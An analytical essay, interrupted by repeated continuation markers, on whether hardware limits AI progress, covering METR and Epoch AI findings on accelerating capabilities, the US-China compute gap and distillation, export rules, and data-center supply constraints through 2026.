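Reinforcement learning visibly sped up overall progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on its index became 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster that October. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not been training their models for those conditions.

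OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat when this happened, so better pretraining at OpenAI cannot have been the cause. Faster growth in hardware doesn't seem to have been the cause either. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, notes that growth in time horizons sped up from about threefold to about tenfold a year while training compute kept growing at its usual three- to fourfold a year.

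According to the post, this probably would not last. Reinforcement learning could grow quickly while it used only a small part of a company's compute, but once it used a large part, it could grow only as fast as the hardware did. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes the same argument and estimates that the whole effect would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year. If so, reinforcement learning provided easy gains only once, and hardware then became the limit again.

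Progress at Anthropic sped up instead. METR investigated it with access to the company's internal data and reported its findings in early November 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought that AI doing AI research was probably responsible for more than half of the acceleration.

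nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of posts begun in 2024, offers a less dramatic interpretation. The 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's, and because OpenAI led the field at the time, its own trend looked like the trend for the whole industry. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. They had their own break in late 2025, of about the same size. The industry did not double its pace twice and end up four times as fast. Two companies each doubled their pace once, at different times, and Anthropic's break may simply be the gain from reinforcement learning arriving later. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 break, since the agents of that time were too weak.

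The scores for the Claude Sonnet models slightly support this reading. Anthropic gained ten points from 3.5 to 3.7 with little change in loss. That is less than half of OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o3, so Anthropic may still have had much of the benefit to come. However, METR had seen Anthropic's internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, which nostalgebraist had not. Readers cannot properly judge how much this advantage matters, because the public version of METR's report omits much of the evidence.

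dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways. The data fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. In this version, part of the acceleration comes from a bigger model and only part from faster research. dprkay suspects that the pace did eventually double, but more recently than METR supposed, and warns that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

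METR, as quoted by dprkay, was sure that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. This matters more to the hardware question than the exact shape of the curve. Whether the cause was reinforcement learning or AIs doing research, Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in its training hardware. That is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the bottleneck claim, but compatible with the weaker form, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing and AIs doing research need chips to run on.

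### Why loss and capability disagree

At OpenAI, capability sped up in 2024 while loss stayed flat. In 2026, loss fell far faster than before, but the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no matching break. Neither did MCI, a measure that METR uses in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). If the sevenfold faster fall in loss had meant that capabilities improved seven times faster, both indexes should have turned sharply upward.

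Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note from December 5, 2026, which proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's pretraining loss and capability scores. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Pretraining loss measures the base model's immediate predictions, while a capability test usually lets the finished model reason for thousands of tokens first. If an older model improves more than a newer one when allowed to write more, the newer model's advantage would look large in the loss and much smaller in the test scores. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

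The units may also be part of the problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that equal steps on an index, or equal falls in loss, need not mean equal gains in ability. People also write benchmarks in response to current models, so the 2024 acceleration in both the Epoch index and the time horizon could come from a shared flaw in measurement. A bend in one of these curves is therefore weak evidence on its own. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is more reliable, because the two models come from the same company and differ greatly in scores but hardly at all in loss.

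### The missing compute figures

OpenAI's chart shows when each model appeared but not how much compute was used to train it. Raschka asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If all 13 models lay close to one falling curve, larger training runs would explain the decline in loss. If the 2026 models lay well below the earlier models' curve, OpenAI would have found better methods or data. The case for the backlog would be stronger if loss fell only when OpenAI used a much bigger cluster.

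The small drop in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 suggests that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.03. If the model with a loss of 0.76 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4.5, the extra compute explains about a quarter of the difference in their losses. If it used 100 times as much, the extra compute explains about half.

Compute should be reported separately for each model's pretraining and reinforcement learning, since only pretraining affects the loss. Some of the training text may also come from other models, whose compute would be missing from the model's total. The date each run began would help too, because a model may be released months after researchers settled on its method. METR saw Anthropic's compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but Anthropic had much of the analysis of possible bottlenecks removed before publication.

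## Comparisons between developers with unequal hardware

Comparing developers is another way to test the bottleneck claim when compute figures for individual models are unavailable. If hardware is the bottleneck, developers with less of it should fall behind in proportion. Chinese developers are the best test because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

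### A tenth of the hardware, seven months behind

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated the hardware gap on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. In 2022, China was adding 30% to 35% of the world's new compute and the United States 45% to 50%. Now about 70% of new AI capacity, measured in watts, goes to the United States and less than 10% to China. He thinks the leading Chinese laboratories have 100 to 200 megawatts each at most, except for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which has much more. OpenAI began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts, 10 to 20 times as much as a typical leading Chinese laboratory.

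If a leading American developer's hardware triples every year, then between two and three years ago it had as much as its Chinese rivals have now. But those rivals have today's methods. If methods improve threefold a year and everybody has the same ones, effective compute at the frontier grows ninefold a year, and the rivals should lag by roughly 13 to 16 months.

The actual lag is about half that. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months in reasoning. So the gap in months has not widened much, although China's share of new compute has fallen steeply since 2022.

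The lag seemed almost to disappear in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3 a few days after SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives K3's score on Artificial Analysis's index of many tests as 57.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, scored 55.7. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

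That figure is probably too low. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a model can catch up in coding and still trail elsewhere, and that progress appears in jumps, so the measured gap depends on who released a model last. Moonshot AI conceded in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". American developers also hold back finished models. Dylan Patel said the best model in existence had finished training in February. The lag would be months longer if it were measured from when models are finished rather than when they go on sale.

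The lag is shorter than the calculation predicts partly because American developers have not put most of their hardware into any one model. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic pretrained Mythos, its largest model family, on less than 200 megawatts for about two months, while it had multiple gigawatts in total. A Chinese laboratory could come close to that if it stopped everything else. The gap between the hardware American developers have and what they use to train a model is an overhang. Patel attributes it to the difficulty of coordinating separate clusters and to reinforcement learning, which does not necessarily improve when a model makes more attempts. He thinks the difference in compute "doesn't matter that much" for now, but he expects training to take a larger share of compute as AI automates more of the research, which would make the American advantage in hardware matter more.

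### DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is unusually well documented. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran throughout. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster would have needed at most about 3 megawatts. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made from V3 with reinforcement learning. R1 came close to the best models of the time on popular benchmarks, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

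At $2 per chip-hour, V3's training cost $5.576 million. According to Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, that figure covers only the final, successful pretraining run and leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments, the training after pretraining, and the cost of serving users. Many people mistook it for the price of catching up with American companies. DeepSeek's hardware was also not obsolete, since the H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first export controls.

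*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved with V3, 20,000 chips would finish the run in 17 days and use less than a third of a 100-megawatt supply. A leading Chinese laboratory therefore has enough compute for the final pretraining run. It is more likely to run short for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

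DeepSeek V4's new design mainly reduces the computation and memory needed to run the model. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model and a tenth as much memory to keep track of earlier text. On reasoning tests, it beat GPT-5.2 and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4.

K3 relied more on size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, so training it took 2.8 times as much computation per token as training DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot estimates that better design and data also made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, its model from a year earlier. Its announcement does not include the training hardware or hours. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune (2026).

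Moonshot may need less hardware than its American rivals for a model of the same quality, but it still does not have enough. Four days after the launch, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that the company had stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the chips to serve them. By the end of July, it was seeking more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for K4, a much larger successor, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

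### Training on American models' answers

Chinese developers can save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. CNAS (2026) points out that distillation frees Chinese developers' limited compute for other work, because American hardware produces the answers.

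People disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using distillation to copy Anthropic's model. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation in a statement that CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* translates. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

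Fable 5 came out only about a month before K3, which limits what Moonshot could have taken from it, but Moonshot could have used the answers of earlier Claude models for much longer. Z.ai, another Beijing developer, provides better evidence that American models' answers matter. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly due to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. But Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, and says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times as large.

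If distillation explains most of the short lag, a fair count of the hardware behind a Chinese model has to include some of the American hardware that trained its teacher. The comparison would then show that copying takes little hardware, but not how much hardware it takes to lead. Distillation would also stop helping once a Chinese model caught up, because there would be no stronger model to learn from.

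### Published methods and the lower cost of following

Chinese developers also save compute by using methods that others have already tested. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that has a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's and was trained with Muon, a published optimizer. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon did substantially better than the standard optimizer at equal compute. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for V4.

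But American companies can read the same papers, and they publish much less about their own methods, so publication should help them at least as much. Publication therefore cannot explain much of why the lag is so short. The papers do show that laboratories with little hardware find methods worth copying, which supports the discovery premise of the overhang argument. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency. This account flatters the company, but the published designs support at least some of it.

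A follower also has the advantage of knowing what can work. OpenAI had to find out whether large-scale reinforcement learning would produce a model that reasons. It had already demonstrated this with o1 four months before DeepSeek released R1. Arriving later also reduces the compute needed for the same result. If methods improve threefold a year, a seven-month delay cuts it nearly in half.

Dylan Patel estimates that a leading American laboratory uses only about a sixth of its R&D compute to develop the models it releases, so a follower that skipped all the research would need only that much. Chinese companies skip far less. In Epoch AI's spending estimates, final training runs take a larger share of R&D compute at Z.ai and MiniMax than at OpenAI, but still less than a quarter, which suggests that these companies avoid some experiments but still run many.

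If Chinese models are cheap because their developers follow the frontier, hardware could still limit how fast the frontier advances, and therefore how fast everyone else can follow. Epoch AI's record fits this explanation, since every model that has led its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. But the United States has other advantages besides hardware. Dylan Patel notes that American investors are more willing than Chinese ones to bet on startups, so some of the hardware gap comes from a difference in funding.

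### Overseas data centers and the rule of November 2026

China's share of new compute includes only the chips inside China. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, such as Malaysia, and according to Dylan Patel they still rely on smuggled ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, suggested that Moonshot had evaded the export controls, and the Commerce Department is investigating, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. The more uncounted hardware Chinese developers have, the less surprising their short lag is, and the more consistent it is with the claim that hardware is the bottleneck.

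A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts the rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, just over a third of the number of chips used to train DeepSeek-V3. Linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires a license to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception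 for American companies.

People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas compute entirely. The new rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

This is some of the most direct evidence that hardware limits the next model, but it is a forecast from unnamed people, and how to read it depends on how much of Moonshot's compute is abroad. If half is, a doubled interval means Moonshot would slow down in proportion to the hardware it lost, but if nine-tenths is, Moonshot expects to make up for most of the loss in other ways. Longer intervals could also bring larger improvements with each release. The 90 days end in mid-February 2027, so any effect on Chinese models should start to appear after that, though it will be hard to separate from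 the effect of the safeguards against distillation, which tightened at about the same time.

### Companies with plenty of hardware and weaker models

More hardware has not been enough to produce the best model. ByteDance's AI laboratory has far more compute than DeepSeek or Moonshot and works under the same export controls. Yet CAISI found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model to date in the five fields it tested, and Moonshot, rather than ByteDance, came within a few points of the American leaders in July.

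The clearest American case is xAI, which develops the Grok models and belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX is building a lot of compute, and Dylan Patel expects it to lease much of it to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2027 because they can pay the most. Dwarkesh Patel described SpaceX as slightly behind and selling compute that it could not use as profitably itself. If xAI lacked only chips, SpaceX would have a strong reason to keep them. But leasing also brings in immediate revenue, so SpaceX might lease out chips even if they would improve Grok.

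Meta, one of the largest buyers of AI hardware, has paid for a competitor's models. Dylan Patel repeated a rumor that Meta once accounted for as much as 10% of Anthropic's business. A company with that much hardware would be unlikely to spend so much on Claude if its own models were as good, though this is weaker evidence than a test score.

Comparisons like these will become harder to interpret, because developers increasingly use the revenue from good models to buy more hardware. Compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, by Dylan Patel's estimate, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. It can therefore outbid companies whose models earn less. If the companies with the best models also have the most chips in 2028, that could be because having more chips helped them build better models, or because they bought the chips with revenue from models that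 were already better.

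## How fast data-center capacity can grow

Developers with successful models can outbid their rivals for chips, but together they can buy no more than the industry makes. The world's AI compute now grows about 2.6-fold a year. Whether it can keep growing this fast depends on a long supply chain. A developer can raise money within months but may wait five years for a new chip factory.

### Gigawatts, chips, performance and dollars

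The growth rate of data-center capacity depends on whether it is measured in power or computing performance. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024, and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its power capacity therefore grew about threefold a year, while its computing performance grew about fourfold because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

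Epoch AI measures performance in H100-equivalents. An H100 can do up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The number of chips grows more slowly than their total performance. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI estimates that their combined performance doubled.

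Peak speed is an incomplete measure of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 finding that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. To write each token, a chip must read the model's parameters and a record of the earlier text from memory. Agents work with very long texts, so their chips often spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. New chips with faster memory and better connections therefore help agents more than their peak speed suggests. Pretraining depends more on raw calculation, so the 2.6-fold figure is a better guide to how fast training capacity is growing.

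Spending is growing even more slowly. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending about 70% a year, and Epoch AI expects worldwide AI spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026. The rest of the growth in compute comes from improvements in performance per dollar.

Growth has slowed since the initial surge after ChatGPT. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, and its latest estimate is 2.6-fold. The combined performance of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will settle at the same rate, since recent chips make up most of the total. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that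 ended in July.

### Dylan Patel's estimates

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that the world would add about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. He called 80 gigawatts an upper bound for 2028. He also said that OpenAI started 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with less, and that each would end the year above 5.

Epoch AI's data roughly support the figure for 2026. If the total computing capacity of AI chips sold, which was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, grows 2.6-fold during 2026, companies will add about 32 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. If new chips provide a third more computing per watt, the added capacity will need about 27 gigawatts.

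Estimates of the world total agree less well. Dylan Patel agreed that there would be more than 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which implies that more than 50 gigawatts already existed at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, Epoch AI's 20 million H100-equivalents would have needed only about 22 gigawatts. Patel may be counting older or less specialized hardware.

His estimates for the two developers look reasonable. Epoch AI puts Anthropic at about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, based on an internal OpenAI memo, and cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each company at the end of 2026. It also reports that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September. At Dylan Patel's price of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, that would pay for 2.7 to 4 gigawatts. Anthropic would have to keep growing very quickly to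 pass 5 gigawatts by the end of December.

For later years, his figures imply that the power added each year will grow more slowly, by 67% in 2027 and 40% in 2028. For the performance added each year to keep growing 2.5-fold, the average new chip would need 1.5 times as much performance per watt in 2027 as in 2026, and 1.8 times as much in 2028 as in 2027. Dylan Patel says the newest chips have three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation, which would be about enough if a generation lasts two years. But performance per watt rose only about 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the performance added each year would grow about 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.8-fold in 2028.

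### The supply chain, stage by stage

Most of the lead times below come from an Epoch AI essay on why compute growth may slow. A lead time here is the time from the decision to invest until the new capacity is usable.

| Stage | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Lithography machines | 12 to 18 months for delivery, and longer if their maker has to expand |
| Chip fabrication | About 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4 to 5 years to build a leading-edge one |
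| Memory | Probably similar to other chip factories |
| Power | 2 to 3 years for a very large plant, though large American plants have taken up to 6 |
| Construction | 1 to 2 years for a data center, 2 to 3 for a very large one |
| Consent | US federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years from 2010 to 2018 |
| Finance | A few months for much of Anthropic's recent borrowing |

Some of these stages can overlap. A company can apply for permits while it raises money, and it can order chips while contractors put up the building.

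**Lithography and fabrication.** Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and the German company Carl Zeiss makes their mirrors. Dylan Patel expects ASML to make about 100 machines a year by 2030, and he thinks demand would justify more.

Dwarkesh Patel found this hard to believe. He estimated that $6 billion of investment in chip factories is enough to produce a gigawatt of chips every year, and that a gigawatt brings in about $100 billion of revenue a year, roughly twice Dylan Patel's figure for Anthropic. He therefore expected somebody to pay Zeiss to make more mirrors. Dylan Patel agreed that the money would eventually reach suppliers like Zeiss, but said that high prices at AI companies take years to affect decisions at the far end of the supply chain. Earlier in 2026, Zeiss had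 not expected to need mirrors for 100 machines a year. Dylan Patel doubted that anybody would fund a much faster expansion before 2029.

**Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted right next to the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies this memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins it to the processor, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. The processors themselves were not the limit. According to figures that Dwarkesh Patel quoted, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 170,000 wafers of memory and 61,000 wafers of processors and other logic chips. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips.)

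If every gigawatt needed about 170,000 wafers of memory, the 30 gigawatts of 2026 would take about 5.1 million wafers, and the 50 expected in 2027 about 8.5 million. Dylan Patel says memory companies are raising their prices very quickly, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the processors, is raising its prices very slowly. That suggests memory is scarcer than processors. AI companies can outbid other buyers for memory, but growth on this scale would eventually need new factories.

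Memory makers have reason to hesitate before building new factories. 박 and 임 (2026), in *'AI 단기 거품론' 시인한 올트먼*, report that Altman asked Samsung's executives in November to invest more. He expected demand for AI memory to explode in the long term, but warned them that it could swing in the short term. A factory that Samsung orders now could open when demand is low.

Data centers go up quickly by the standards of heavy industry. xAI completed its first Colossus site in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that developers take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months, and its computing capacity has doubled every seven months.

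Electricity is harder to expand. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the same share of Dylan Patel's 150 gigawatts goes there over three years, American data centers will need around 108 gigawatts of new supply at full load. The whole country generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. Companies can build their own gas plants, but they are competing for turbines, and some buyers have resold turbines at a profit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits* that grid capacity is the limit in Europe.

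Opposition to data centers in the United States has moved from individual towns to state governments. Dylan Patel described a ban in New York, moratoriums in Texas, and an attempt in Ohio to make developers pay the property taxes of everyone living nearby. He expects such measures to reduce supply and raise costs.

How much state opposition slows total capacity growth depends on whether developers can build elsewhere. If the United States adds about 21 gigawatts in 2026, a state that blocks a one-gigawatt project stops about 5% of the year's additions, or less if the developer finds another site. But a powered site with permits is hard to replace, and delaying a gigawatt by a year costs $10 billion to $15 billion in lost rent. Opposition in a few states probably moves construction elsewhere more than it reduces the total. Restrictions in Texas matter more than most, because developers have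 gone there for land and power.

**Finance.** A developer can now borrow far more than its revenue seems to justify. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the debt without Broadcom's guarantee.

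Another $15.2 billion is funding 1.43 gigawatts of buildings, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent. Chips and buildings together cost around $45 billion a gigawatt, close to the upper estimate of $50 billion from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

The Information, by contrast, calls capital rather than compute the primary bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies. Each view could be right for different companies. Lenders will finance Anthropic because Google and Broadcom back it, but a small cloud company usually needs a signed customer contract before it can borrow.

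This arrangement also concentrates risk. In November 2026, Altman pointed out that many hardware suppliers are planning around the same few buyers (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than a quarter in a month. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would depend more on borrowing or reserves. Money is not the tightest limit yet, but if lenders lost confidence it could become so within months, much sooner than any factory could close the gap in memory supply.

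Memory is probably the tightest limit on growth at the end of 2026, followed by power and permits, particularly in the United States. Lithography seems more likely to be a limit at the end of the decade.

### Why longer lead times could slow growth

Epoch AI's essay on lead times argues that compute will grow more slowly even if every stage can expand. Nobody knows how much a thousand times more compute would earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for it all at once. They will pay for perhaps ten times as much, wait for the AI company to build it and sell the resulting models, and then decide whether to fund the next step. Each step also takes longer than the one before. A company can simply order tens of thousands of chips, but hundreds of thousands need a new data center, and tens of millions may need new chip factories.

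Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Compute grows 3.2-fold a year if a tenfold increase takes two years, 2.2-fold if it takes three, and 1.6-fold if it takes five. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

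The slowdown has not reached the leading developers so far. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year. Investors funded Anthropic's latest expansion before seeing what the previous one had earned, and much of its debt was in place before its revenue jumped in 2026.

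The argument is stronger for companies further back in the supply chain. Memory makers and Zeiss have the longest lead times, and they are waiting for proof that demand will last. Developers have also held back at times, as Anthropic did for fear of ordering more than it could pay for. Epoch AI gives several reasons why its estimate could be too pessimistic, including faster construction, political pressure to build, and robots that do some of the work. It also notes that the argument applies to a company's total compute. Developers could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of that total.

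### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a training run would be technically possible by 2030. It assumed a run could last between two and nine months, and calculated the largest run that each of four possible constraints would allow.

| Limit | Largest possible run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
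| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is a limit because the steps of a training run happen in sequence and each takes some minimum time, however many chips a company has. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected power to become the limit first and chip manufacturing second.

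Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a 27-megawatt cluster. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed from 5,000 times that of Llama 3.1 to about 200 times, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

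Two years later, Epoch AI's forecast for power looks much too low. It expected American data centers to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. By Dylan Patel's estimates, the country is adding around 21 gigawatts in 2026 to the roughly 15 it already had, which would take it past 30 four years early. Even if he is a third too high, it would pass 30 in 2027. Epoch AI also expected the best-supplied company to be able to put about 8 gigawatts into one training run by 2030, and two companies may each have more than 5 in total by the end of 2026.

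Which limit takes effect first has been less clear than Epoch AI expected. Microsoft's trouble finding powered buildings for its chips fits the forecast. But memory and packaging held back chip production in 2025, and memory is still scarce. In 2024, Epoch AI had said that both were limiting chip output, but it expected manufacturers' expansion plans to deal with them.

Unlike power, training runs have not outgrown the forecast. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost exactly what fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would predict. Anthropic's Mythos finished pretraining about seven months later and used less than 200 megawatts for two months, according to Dylan Patel. If its chips did 8-bit arithmetic at 30% of their peak speed, the run used at most about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly half of what the trend would predict by then. Companies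 may since have trained larger models without disclosing it. But if these two runs are representative, hardware has grown faster than the largest training runs, which would leave some overhang for training.

The 2024 forecast was about what companies could do, not what they would choose to do. Its figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 is still within reach, but training runs would have to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4's level.

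### Whether the shortage will ease

In December 2026, Altman said that planned construction could ease the pressure on data centers, EconoTimes reported. This is plausible for OpenAI, which expected in an internal forecast to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will take 40% to 50% of the compute the world adds in 2027, up from about 30% in 2026. Much of OpenAI's relief would therefore come from outbidding other buyers, who would find compute harder to get.

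Worldwide, demand seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the capacity to run a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold. Even if capacity grew at the 4.6-fold rate from November, demand would more than double relative to supply each year. The level of demand is much less certain than its growth. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could together have generated 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model when requests were short, but only 500 million when they were very long. Epoch AI put demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. There was therefore plenty of capacity for ordinary chatbot questions, which are short, but possibly too little for agents, whose requests can be very long.

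Some of that growth in demand will disappear as prices change. Users may move to smaller models, which generate many more tokens on the same chips, and developers have a strong incentive to make models cheaper to run. Token counts also don't distinguish between a token from a tiny model and one from Mythos.

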